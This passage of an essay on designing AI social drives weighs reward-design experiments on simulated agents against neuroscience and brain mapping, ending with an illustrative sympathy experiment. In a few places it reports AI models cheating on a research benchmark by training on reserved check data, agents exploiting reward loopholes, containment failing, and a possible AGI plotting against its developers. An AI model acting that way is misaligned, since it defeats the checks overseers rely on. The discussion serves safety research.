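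If Cannell is right, a designer would have fewer drives to find, and experience in a rich simulation would turn those drives into something like human morality. Researchers could also vary the simulated societies, as Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the coin.

Byrnes objects that agents in a simulation would learn to care about one another, and that nobody can say whether they would also care about people. The AI might see people as friends, as strangers or as things its social drives do not apply to. He notes that people's social drives apply to animals only sometimes, and not, for example, when people run factory farms. Cannell replies that it would be odd for an agent raised among realistic simulated people not to recognise real people as thinking beings, since humans readily see minds in animals and even in objects.

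The CoinRun results support Byrnes here. An agent that helps everyone in its simulation may have learned to care about minds in general, about beings that look a certain way, or about partners who can return a favour. As long as these always go together, the reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the agent may learn whichever is easiest. Recognising that a person has a mind also isn't enough to make an agent care, since the agent that could see its partner's hunger still didn't share food. But Cannell's simulations could test these possibilities one at a time, for example with partners who look unfamiliar or can never return a favour. That would take care, and the researchers would still have to think of the right differences to test.

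Cannell says that empathy is probably more fragile than curiosity, because it depends on what the agent has learned about other minds, and that it may be hard to scale up correctly. He and Byrnes both expect curiosity to be easy to build and empathy to be difficult, and both think developers might leave empathy out. They disagree mainly about how much a simulation could reveal in time to be useful. Testing capable agents would also require containing them, which is itself risky.

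### Failures at every size

A more modest hope is that researchers can study how agents fail at each level of capability and use the trend to predict how more capable ones will fail. Golechha and colleagues compare this to biologists studying mice or flies. Biologists can check their conclusions against the animal they care about, but nobody can yet examine a dangerous future AI. Golechha and colleagues therefore suggest studying systems that acquire their faults the way the future system plausibly would. By that standard, a grid world is a reasonable stand-in for a brain-like agent's early learning, and a language model is a better stand-in for the AI systems companies are building now.

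More capable agents have cheated in more sophisticated ways, but the frequency of cheating has not followed a simple pattern. Pan and colleagues would have missed the abrupt changes they found if their tests had stopped at a slightly smaller network. Testing more sizes makes researchers more likely to see a change soon after it begins, but it doesn't let them predict the size at which the next one will occur.

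Some findings should still carry over better than others. If a small agent exploits a loophole in its reward, a larger one can probably do the same, so this kind of failure is a good reason to discard a reward function. Failures caused by incompetence are less informative. The agents that kept pressing Metoyer's button missed a strategy that would have earned them more reward, and a better learner might have found it. Helpful agents are the hardest to interpret, because they may help only until they find something that earns more reward. Researchers could check this by training increasingly large agents on the same reward and giving each one a way to earn more by not helping.

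## Which route is faster, and which is safer?

Researchers can run more checks of this kind when each one takes less time and money. Experiments on artificial agents are much quicker than experiments on animals. The value of that speed is less clear, because researchers also need good ideas to test, and either kind of research could bring dangerous AI closer.

### From idea to result

Booth and colleagues gave people an hour to design an agent for the world of the hungry and thirsty animal, which was enough time to try several reward functions. Bigger agents take longer to train, though. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave researchers eight harder problems from AI development, such as training a language model or modelling human preferences. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to train AI, and had to end within five days. An attempt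 by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, most of it salary. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPU accounted for at most $100. These figures are only a rough guide to reward design, but they suggest that a serious experiment takes days and that researchers' time costs far more than computing.

An experiment on a brain circuit takes months. Researchers have to breed suitable mice, operate on them to deliver the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and usually wait some weeks for the cells to make enough of it. Then they train and test the mice, and finally examine their brains to check that the light reached the right cells. Answering one question can take many such experiments. In 2011, researchers showed that switching on a few hundred hunger cells makes a mouse eat, and in 2023 researchers were still testing whether the activity of those cells is unpleasant.

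An experimenter could write both versions of hunger as reward functions and train small agents on them in an afternoon. This is faster than studying mice partly because it answers an easier question. It would show how each version makes an agent behave, but not which version mice have.

### Ten drives at five strengths

Suppose a researcher has ten candidate drives and wants to try each at five strengths. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible settings. The cost of trying them all depends on how long it takes to train an agent:

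| Training per setting | Total | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU-minute | 19 GPU-years | 1 week | $0.4 million |
| One GPU-hour | 1,100 GPU-years | 1.1 years | $24 million |
| One GPU-day | 27,000 GPU-years | 27 years | $586 million |

Training ten agents per setting, to account for chance variation between runs, would take ten times as much compute. A full search is therefore practical for agents in grid worlds but not for agents that take a day to train, and even those would be far less capable than the systems that worry safety researchers.

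A researcher can often avoid the full search. If the drives did not affect one another, the researcher could test each one separately, using 50 settings. If they interacted only in pairs, testing 25 combinations for each of the 45 pairs would take 1,125 settings and cost $67,500 at one GPU-day per setting. But drives may well interact in more complicated ways. Byrnes finds it hard to work out what Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward would do in an AI, and harder to work out what they would do together.

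Random sampling requires no assumption about interactions. If 1% of the settings are good, the chance that n random tries all miss them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 299 tries. At one GPU-day each, those tries cost about $18,000. If only one setting in a million is good, it takes about three million tries. The number of possible settings therefore matters less than the fraction that are good, and nobody knows that fraction for drives that make an agent care about people.

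Still, nobody could run even the 299-setting search on animals, because each setting would need its own strain of mice with precisely altered drives.

### Mapping a mouse brain

Neuroscientists could map all the neurons in a brain and their connections, then look for the circuits in that map, called a connectome, instead of studying one circuit at a time. In a proposal for IFP, an American think tank, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne point out that nobody has yet mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

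The largest brain map so far is of a male fruit fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* from September 2026. It contains over 166,000 neurons, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports, while a mouse has about 70 million. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre, out of roughly 500. It contains about 120,000 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and more than half a billion connections between cells, according to Princeton University (2025).

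Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Software follows each neuron's branches from image to image, but it sometimes loses a branch or joins two cells together, so people have to check its work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron proofreading one sample of human cortex. At that rate, a mouse brain would need 245 million hours, or more than 120,000 people working for a year.

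The cost is falling quickly. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts it at $16,500 per neuron for the first map of a worm's nervous system and about $100 for recent maps of young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that it will approach $1 by 2030. For 70 million neurons, these rates would mean:

| Cost per neuron | Cost of a mouse brain |
|---|---|
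| $16,500, as for the worm | $1.2 trillion |
| $100, as for zebrafish | $7 billion |
| $1, projected for 2030 | $70 million |
| $0.43, needed for Marblestone and Payne's estimate | $30 million |

The hoped-for saving would come mainly from less proofreading. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) describes a method in which each cell makes a random combination of 18 marker proteins. A microscope shows these as colours, so the software can identify a cell by its colours as well as its shape. If all 2¹⁸ combinations were equally common, two neighbouring cells would have the same one only once in 262,144 cases. In December 2024, Payne predicted that the method would make a mouse connectome 100 times cheaper and that one could be finished within five years. He leads E11 Bio, the non-profit developing the method, so his prediction is best read as a target.

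Marblestone and Payne want the US government to spend $150 million over five years mapping the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These animals have very different social lives, which suits the comparison of steering circuits that Marblestone wants. The team would map ten cubic millimetres in the first year, finish the male mouse's brain by the end of the second and label its reward circuits in the third.

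Actual funding has been less reliable. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also aims to map a whole mouse brain, through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which started in 2023. NIH expects it to take ten years, and its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites applications until February 2027. One of the programme's larger projects, at the Allen Institute, received $5.6 million in 2024 and runs until August 2028, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. But in 2025, the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants at Harvard, worth over $4 million, for mapping ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* describes that work as a test of whether the technique could be extended to a whole brain.

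Smaller maps may be more useful for studying drives. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for an earlier fly connectome, now wants to help other researchers make small maps that they can compare, as he explains in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Researchers could use such maps to compare the hypothalamus of a sociable species with that of a solitary relative. Mapping only the hypothalamus, a small part of the brain, would be far cheaper than mapping five whole brains, although each map would cut off connections at its edges.

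Researchers have made more progress with cell atlases, which list the types of cell in a region but not how they are connected. HYPOMAP, a 2025 atlas of the human hypothalamus, sorts more than 400,000 cells by which genes are active in them. Most types of neuron there have close counterparts in mice, so a mouse map is more likely to help explain human drives. But neither an atlas nor a connectome shows what a circuit computes. Many cells in the hypothalamus also communicate through chemicals that spread beyond their direct connections, and methods for tracking these chemicals across a whole brain are still poor. A complete map would give researchers much better hypotheses about a drive, which they would then have to test in living animals.

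### Where AI saves time

AI already helps map brains by tracing neurons. In computer experiments, it can now do nearly everything, including deciding what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well it makes that decision. In each attempt, a person or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI model, always the same one, wrote the code. If the best human needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and an AI model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

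The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

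AI should speed up computer experiments more than animal ones. Suppose an animal study takes two months of planning and analysis and eight months of breeding, surgery and testing. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the study would still take eight months instead of ten, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. Suppose a reward-design experiment takes 14 days of planning and programming and two days of training. If AI cut the 14 days to one, the experiment would take three days instead of 16, so it would be more than five times as fast.

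AI could help animal research more by choosing better experiments. Cutting five rounds of surgery and testing to two would save more than a year. But Jaffe and Sherburn tested only AI research, and their problems were easier than most biology in that the researcher got a quick, clear score for each attempt.

There is no such score for caring about people either, so Jaffe and Sherburn's most relevant test for social drives is the one where they hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts could see their scores. Even so, the result suggests that AI will speed up the search for a good social drive less than the headline figure implies.

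The models were also worse than people at judging whether an improvement was real. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. This would be a serious weakness in reward design, where the same reward function can score very differently from one training run to the next.

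### The supply of ideas

Faster testing helps less if researchers have few good ideas to test. Suppose someone needs a year to think of a promising reward function. The whole cycle then takes 18 months with a six-month animal experiment, or just over 12 months with a one-day computer experiment. The computer test is about 180 times as fast, but the cycle is only about 1.5 times as fast.

Byrnes's own work suggests that developing the ideas can take years, even without laboratory work. He based his theory of human social drives on existing literature and a lot of thought, and he worked on the problem for years before publishing a sketch in 2024. Some of the missing evidence may already be published. For example, he says the wiring of some small part of the hypothalamus could provide a helpful hint, and a paper he has not read may already describe it. AI could greatly speed up the reading of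 such papers.

It is less clear whether AI can supply new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final solutions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the models' best attempts. But the human experts' solutions had no new components either. Of these, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component. The problems could evidently be solved without new ideas, so the result does not show that AI is unable to have them. A reward function that makes an agent care about people might also be a new combination of known parts.

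Someone also has to decide which ideas to test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5, the best-known model in the comparison, agreed with their preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would be right about half the time, though with only 92 pairs the score would often be up to ten points higher or lower by luck. So in August 2026, this model was barely better than guessing at picking the more promising project. The experts themselves disagreed fairly often, so there may not yet be a reliable way to tell which project is more promising.

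Fast experiments can produce ideas as well as test them. Singh and colleagues learned by trying thousands of reward functions that a penalty for thirst helps an agent eat. A researcher who can test an idea in a day can try many that turn out to be bad. This helps most when a surprising result is easy to notice, such as an agent eating more. A subtle change in the agent's motives would be much easier to miss.

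The slower route may also finish too late. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the recent trend will continue and holds for the much larger experiments at leading AI companies. If it were right, superintelligent AI would arrive before the mouse connectome that Payne hopes for by the end of 2029, whereas reward-design experiments could at least start immediately.

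### Better rewards and more capable agents

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, and curiosity is the clearest example among drives. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things right before scoring, so agents rewarded only for points learned almost nothing. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and their agent beat the average human score. A reward for doing new things helped the simulated bird in the same way.

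Byrnes does not think developers need better reward functions to build a dangerous AI. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for a superintelligent AI, though not for one that cares about people. He does not credit people's reward functions for their ability to start and run companies. If he is right, research on social drives would do little to bring dangerous AI closer, because developers could build it without those drives.

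His argument is more convincing for social drives than for reward design in general. Even if a simple reward function is eventually enough, a better one could get developers there sooner, as curiosity did in Montezuma's Revenge. Social drives can also have commercial value, since groups of agents with guilt or a wish for influence collected more apples than selfish ones. A company that runs large teams of AI agents might want such drives just to get more work out of them.

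Another problem with automatic search is that better methods will probably first benefit people whose goals are easy to measure. The program by Ma and colleagues can write a reward function for any task that has a score, and profit or success in persuading people is much easier to score than care. Researchers who want to limit this could publish what they learn about particular social drives while using search methods that are already public.

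### Maps of the cortex

Neuroscience also risks helping people build unsafe AGI. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the brain's reward function but not the cortex's learning algorithm, because understanding that algorithm could allow someone to build a brain-like AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. In the scenario he plans for, such an AGI would need very little computing power, so many groups could build one soon after the first group did.

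The mapping of mammal brains has so far concentrated on regions that learn. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain is from the visual cortex, and the largest comparable human sample is from another part of the cortex. The cancelled Harvard project would have mapped part of the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. Byrnes places all of these regions in the brain's learning subsystem. Marblestone and Payne similarly complain that the existing maps leave out the deep regions most relevant to reward and social behaviour.

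Their own plan would not avoid the problem, because it would publish a map of the whole mouse brain, including the cortex, a year before the work on its reward circuits. Payne also promotes brain maps for their benefits to medicine and AI safety and as a source of blueprints for powerful AI that learns continually and uses little energy. He may have good reasons to appeal to several groups of funders, but some people who use the maps will be looking for the algorithm that Byrnes does not want them to find.

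Byrnes still favours connectomics, partly because it could eventually lead to whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain, which he would like to see before brain-like AGI. A wiring map also doesn't directly show how connections change during learning, so extracting an algorithm from it would take further work. The risk also depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. If language models reach superintelligence first, a map of the cortex adds little danger, but knowledge of the brain's drives would also be harder to use.

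Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would carry less of this risk, as would experiments on drives in small artificial agents, provided they used ordinary learning algorithms. Researchers in both fields may still be tempted to study learning, because they cannot fully explain how a drive produces a motive without explaining how the brain or agent learns from the drive.

### Testing and publishing

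Small reward-design experiments are about as safe as any research, because an agent in a grid world, like a mouse with altered drives, cannot copy itself to another laboratory. Testing whether a drive still works in powerful AI is more dangerous because it requires a much more capable agent, which might have the wrong motives. The researchers would be running the test because they did not yet know whether it did.

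Byrnes expects a newly started brain-like AGI to flail at best, and at worst to make dangerous plans against its developers while they are still shaping its motives. He therefore wants someone to build a very secure test environment where it could learn without getting onto the internet. He rates this three stars out of five as a research priority, partly because he doesn't know enough about the subject to champion it. Models that OpenAI was training attacked Hugging Face, which shows that containment can fail with current systems.

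The AI models that run experiments need supervision too. Jaffe and Sherburn blocked their models from running code themselves, had other AI models monitor the messages between the two sides, and then checked every attempt for cheating. In a third of the invalid solutions, the model had trained on data reserved for checking its work. None of the final solutions from the newest models broke the rules, which the researchers attribute partly to their careful instructions and task design. An AI that searched for social drives would need at least as much checking.

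Once an experiment works, researchers have to decide whether to publish it. Byrnes says nearly everyone he would describe as working towards brain-like AGI is strongly committed to publishing ideas and code promptly. He includes academics, well-known researchers such as LeCun, and his own employer, Astera. He thinks most of these people also dismiss the risk of human extinction or believe in an easy solution that would not work.

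Openness would help spread a safe reward function. Byrnes imagines that the people who build the first brain-like AGI will probably not come to him for advice, and they cannot use a safety method they have never heard of. But openness would also spread an effective learning algorithm to anyone with enough computers, including people who ignored the accompanying advice on rewards. Brain mappers are just as committed to openness, though nobody could withdraw a published map of the cortex if it later proved dangerous. Marblestone and Payne propose an online viewer that any AI laboratory could use, and Payne says that E11 Bio shares its results and technology quickly.

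### Animals and agents

Experiments on drives can harm the animals. Researchers have starved mice by destroying their hunger cells, isolated social animals and trapped rats. Mapping a brain requires a dead animal, but many researchers can use the same map, so a good one might reduce the number of experiments on living animals. Replacing animals with artificial agents would spare the animals, but the experiments could still cause suffering if the agents can suffer.

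Many reward functions include penalties that researchers compare to pain or hunger. A penalty is only a negative number, however, and its sign means less than one might think. Suppose a programmer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, and c / (1 − γ) to each of the agent's initial estimates, where γ is the discount. The prediction error then changes by

c + γ · c / (1 − γ) − c / (1 − γ) = c − c = 0

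The agent learns and behaves exactly as before, and if c is large enough, it never receives a negative reward. It would be strange if this turned an agent in pain into a happy one, so anyone who thinks such agents can suffer needs to look at more than the sign of the reward. They could look at whether things go worse than the agent expected, since the prediction errors stay the same.

The agents in most of these experiments are very simple, and few people would give a table of numbers the same moral weight as a mouse. But testing every combination of ten drives at five strengths, with ten agents for each, would take about 98 million agents, so even a very small chance that each one suffers could add up. The concern becomes more serious with capable agents, particularly if researchers give them detailed copies of human emotions.

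This is not high among Byrnes's worries about a single short-lived AGI. He cares much more about what it would decide, because its decisions could affect the whole future, including how many other minds come to exist and what their lives are like. A researcher can share that priority and still avoid unnecessary harm, for example by testing strong pain-like signals only in the simplest agents needed to answer the question.

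## How could the two kinds of research be combined?

By exchanging ideas since the 1980s, neuroscientists and AI researchers have worked out how brains learn from reward. This is the best precedent for joint research on drives, although drives are a harder problem.

### Prediction errors in monkeys and mice

The simulated mouse in the corridor corrected its table by temporal-difference learning, a method inspired by experiments on how animals learn to predict. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it to psychologists and biologists in the early 1980s. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used it to explain recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys.

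In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

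The prediction error changes in the same way. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey does not expect it, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the light predicts the juice, the error when the juice arrives is 1 − 1 = 0, and the unexpected light produces the positive error instead. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The idea was slow to gain acceptance. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected an earlier paper on the primate data seven times before it appeared in 1996.

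In the next round, the theory came before the recordings. An ordinary agent learns the average reward, while an agent with distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole range of possible rewards. It can do this by keeping many estimates that weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. An estimate V that gives both kinds of surprise the same weight settles at 5. If good surprises count three times as much, it settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5, and if bad surprises count three times as much, it settles at 2.5.

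A reward of 6 is then a bad surprise relative to the highest estimate and a good one relative to the other two. If dopamine neurons work like this, some should need a larger reward than others before their firing increases, and these should be the neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises. Will Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in mice in 2020. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons differed enough that the range of rewards could be reconstructed from their activity.

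*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes simulated agents built from recorded neurons. Agents based on the neurons that connect to two specific regions estimated rewards more accurately than an agent based on all the recorded neurons.

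### Why drives are harder

The formula for the prediction error takes the reward r as given. Schultz and colleagues say a brain would need access to a measure of reward to compute the error, but their model does not explain where that measure comes from. The recordings also reveal little about its source, because the neurons responded the same way to juice and a morsel of apple. One learning rule also seems to apply to every kind of reward, so researchers had a single equation to test, whereas each drive may have its own rule.

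There is a mathematical obstacle too. Ng and colleagues showed that a programmer can add reward based on a potential Φ without changing which behaviour is best. A trained agent's estimates then fall by exactly Φ, and the prediction error becomes

( r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ) + γ( V(s′) − Φ(s′) ) − ( V(s) − Φ(s) ) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the error without the added reward. With the potentials used earlier for the corridor (0, 0.5 and 1 for the first three squares), the mouse's errors are:

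| Event, after training | Food reward only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from square 2 to square 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.40 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.40 = 0 |
| Step from square 3, food there | 1 − 1.00 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Step from square 3, food missing | 0 − 1.00 = −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |

A scientist who watched both mice and recorded all their prediction errors could not tell which reward function each one had. Recording them before training would help if all the estimates started at zero, because the first step from square 2 to square 3 would then give an error of 0 in one mouse and 0.4 in the other. But a mouse with only the food reward would also show an error of 0.4 if it were born with estimates equal to the potentials. Many reward functions differ in ways that affect behaviour, but to distinguish some of them, neuroscientists have to trace the circuit that computes the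 reward.

Dabney and colleagues took a pattern predicted by a theory of learning and then found it in the brain. Nobody has yet done this for a drive. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for homeostatic reward comes closest, but it reproduced animal data they already had.

### Attempts to join the two

The aintelope project simulates instincts in toy worlds, which is a way to start with few resources. Such a simulation can show what an instinct makes an agent do. Researchers can learn about animals from it only if they also compare the agents with animals, ideally on behaviour that nobody used when designing the instinct.

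The broadest plan is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues from ten institutions, including E11 Bio. It evaluates several ways neuroscience could make AI safer, such as copying how brains represent the world, imitating bodies and senses, training AI further on brain data, and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI systems. Most of these concern how a brain perceives and thinks, and would do more to help an AI understand people than to make it care about them. Training on brain data might do more to make it care, but the recordings would probably have to include the deep regions that compute reward, which are hard to record in people. In an essay for The Transmitter, one of the roadmap's authors lists how brains balance competing rewards among the safety-relevant questions that neuroscientists still understand poorly.

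Byrnes wants to begin with personality research because the data already exist. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he compares a person's genes to an AGI's source code and their adult character to the trained model, and wants to work out how genes shape character. He chose this project because it seemed useful and possible to start immediately.

Artificial agents could make the project more rigorous. For example, Byrnes believes that many autistic people care less about being liked than their level of compassion would suggest, and he has suggested a reason. If their arousal rises very easily, a distant voice is enough to trigger the circuit for sympathy, while eye contact is overwhelming, so they avoid it. A researcher could make arousal rise more easily in a group of agents, changing nothing else, and see whether both effects follow. If they did, the explanation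 would at least be coherent, and the agents might show other effects to look for in people.

Personality data alone will often fit several explanations. Suppose compassion has strength g × s₁ and the wish for approval has strength g × s₂, where g is the strength of a shared brain circuit, and s₁ and s₂ measure how easily distant and direct contact, respectively, activate it. If the logarithms of g, s₁ and s₂ vary independently and with equal variance between people, the logarithms of the two traits will have a correlation of 0.5. Two separate circuits that depend on some of the same genes could produce the same correlation. Researchers can use AI agents to test which explanations produce the observed pattern, but they would need brain data to choose among those that do.

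Byrnes also wants a language in which researchers could write down innate drives and easily see why they work. He hopes even his convoluted account of honesty would look simple in it. His plan for 2026, in *My AGI safety research*, includes writing reward functions and training environments as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and working out which parts can be tested in advance.

With such a language, a neuroscientist could write down a guess about a circuit and a programmer could run it in an agent. The language would also narrow an automatic search. If it had five optional parts, such as a detector for other people or a rule for when to stop learning, there would be only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of parts to try before tuning their strengths.

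### An experiment on sympathy

The following design is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An agent lives in a room with apples, next to a partner that has none. A hatch between the rooms always lets the agent pass an apple through. A lamp is on whenever the partner is hungry. A door between the rooms is sometimes open, and then the agent can see the partner's round face and hear it cry if it is hungry. The agent's reward function, a very simple form of Sympathy Reward, looks like this:

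```
at every step:
    present  = face_detector(view)        # inborn: 1 for a round face, else 0
    distress = predictor(view, lamp)      # learned: from 0 to 1
    if present = 1 or pause = off:
        move predictor towards cry        # 1 if the agent hears a cry, else 0
    reward = apples_eaten − 0.2 × distress
```

The learning pause is the condition in the fourth line. With the pause on, the predictor learns only while the partner is in view, but it still produces an output when the door is shut. The lamp was its only cue that a cry was coming, so it will probably keep responding to the lamp. With the pause off, it also learns while the door is shut, when the lamp comes on and no cry follows.

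The example merges the two learning pauses that Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It uses the cry in place of what the agent would learn from its own feelings.

Giving away an apple lowers the agent's reward by 1. If the apple keeps the partner fed for ten steps, the agent avoids a penalty of up to 10 × 0.2 = 2. Ignoring discounting, helping therefore increases the agent's total reward as long as the predicted distress is above 0.5. Suppose the predictor corrects a tenth of its error at each step. The pause keeps its output near 1 while the door is shut. Without the pause, the output would fall from 1 to 0.9⁷ = 0.48 after seven steps with the lamp on, and helping would no longer increase the agent's total reward.

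The researcher trains one group of agents with the pause and one without. A third group pauses equally often but at random moments, to test whether any effect comes only from slower learning. A fourth group has no distress term. About 40 training runs per group would give a good chance of detecting whether the pause raised the share of helpful agents from 50% to 80%.

After training, the agents take two tests and keep learning during both. In the first, the door stays shut for a long time, and the researcher counts how often the agent feeds its absent partner. In the second, the door is open but the partner has a square face, which the detector misses. As a check, the researcher also turns on the lamp when the agent can see that the other room is empty.

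| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Only agents with the pause keep feeding the absent partner | The pause works as Byrnes supposes, at least with this learning algorithm |
| Agents feed the absent partner with or without the pause | Agents like these do not need it |
| A random pause works just as well | Slower learning is enough |
| No group feeds the absent partner | The predictor fails to carry over to the shut door, or the agents miss a strategy that pays |
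| Agents feed a square-faced partner | Their concern reaches beyond what the detector recognises |
| Agents ignore a square-faced partner | The detector or the predictor limits whom they help |
| Agents feed the empty room | They respond to the lamp whether or not anyone needs help |

The second result would count against Byrnes's argument in *Against empathy-by-default*. If that argument is right, an agent without a pause should lose its concern for a partner it can't see.

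The two tests may well favour different agents. Suppose the predictor's output for a hungry partner with a square face starts at 0.3. With the pause, the detector doesn't fire, so the predictor never learns from the cries and the agent never helps. Without the pause, the output passes 0.5 after four steps. The pause would then prevent the agent from coming to care about a new partner, even though it protects concern for partners the agent already cares about. An obvious fix is to let the predictor learn whenever the agent is attending to something it can see or hear, which is closer to what Byrnes proposes for the brain.

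A neuroscientist could look for the same pause in rats, which sometimes free trapped companions. In the monkeys, firing dropped when the juice failed to arrive, so ordinary predictions evidently do not pause when an expected event doesn't happen. For sympathy to survive a companion's absence, something must either prevent a similar drop in the signal that trains the social predictor or keep the predictor from learning from that drop.

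The experimenter could teach a rat that a tone means its companion is trapped, then play the tone repeatedly with the companion out of sight and record the signal. If the signal stays flat and the rat keeps trying to help, the experimenter could use light to make the signal drop. If the rat then stopped helping, that would strongly support the theory. Experiments with the agents would already have shown roughly how concern fades without a pause, and the rat experiments would show which condition for learning a brain uses.

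A study in people allows a rougher comparison. USC Dornsife reports that participants came to care more about someone after that person's happiness had been linked to rewards for themselves, and that the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. A predictor that kept learning would eventually lose such a link, but it could lose it slowly, so the study doesn't show that this learning pauses in people.

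In the same small world, the researcher could also give the agent a cover for the lamp. Covering the lamp would end the agent's distress without its having to give up an apple, much as a person can look away from someone who is suffering. Another test would be to reverse the lamp while the door is shut, so that it comes on when the partner is full. An agent with the pause would then keep sending apples at the wrong times. Byrnes sees a dilemma here, and leans towards letting an AGI keep updating. He also no longer thinks that pausing by itself makes an agent kind, since it can equally well preserve a phobia.

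The biggest worry about human-like drives in *My AGI safety research* is that they may work only in an agent that runs at human speed in a human society, among others of similar power. The effect of speed is easy to test with an agent that takes ten steps for each one its partner takes. Without the pause, this agent would lose its concern before its partner had taken a single step.

### Results that would decide between the routes

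If joint experiments like this keep producing better drives than agent experiments alone, researchers will have good reason to go on paying for the neuroscience. Several kinds of result would count for or against doing without it:

| | Favours agents alone | Counts against agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the drive | A search finds a drive to help without ideas from biology | Searches succeed only after someone adds a part taken from brain research |
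| Settings | Agents still help with new learning algorithms, bodies, worlds and partners | Each change requires a new search |
| Scale | Larger agents still help when not helping would earn them more | Helping disappears as agents grow, without warning |
| Prediction | Small agents allow correct predictions of how larger ones fail | Larger agents fail in ways that only the brain research had suggested |
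| Direct contest | Drives found by search do as well as one copied from a traced circuit | The copied drive does clearly better |

The most informative approach would be to compare a drive from reward-design experiments with one from neuroscience on the same tests. Researchers would have to fix the tests before seeing either drive, and allow the same amount of computing for tuning each. This can't be done yet because nobody has traced a circuit for a human social drive. A traced circuit for hunger or parental care in mice would allow a trial run much sooner.

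Failures are harder to interpret, because a search that finds no drive that makes agents care could have used poor candidates, a poor test or agents that are too simple. Byrnes points out that questions in neuroscience have answers, because the brain does work somehow, while a solution to the alignment problem may not exist. A few failed searches would therefore be weak evidence about whether experiments on agents can replace brain research. They would be stronger evidence if researchers then added one part from brain research, such as the learning pause, and the same search succeeded.

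A drive that passed tests in small worlds would still have to pass them in agents that can tell when they are being tested. Researchers would want to know why the drive works before relying on it in those agents. They could check an explanation by using it to predict which kind of help would disappear if each part of the drive were removed, then removing the parts one at a time.
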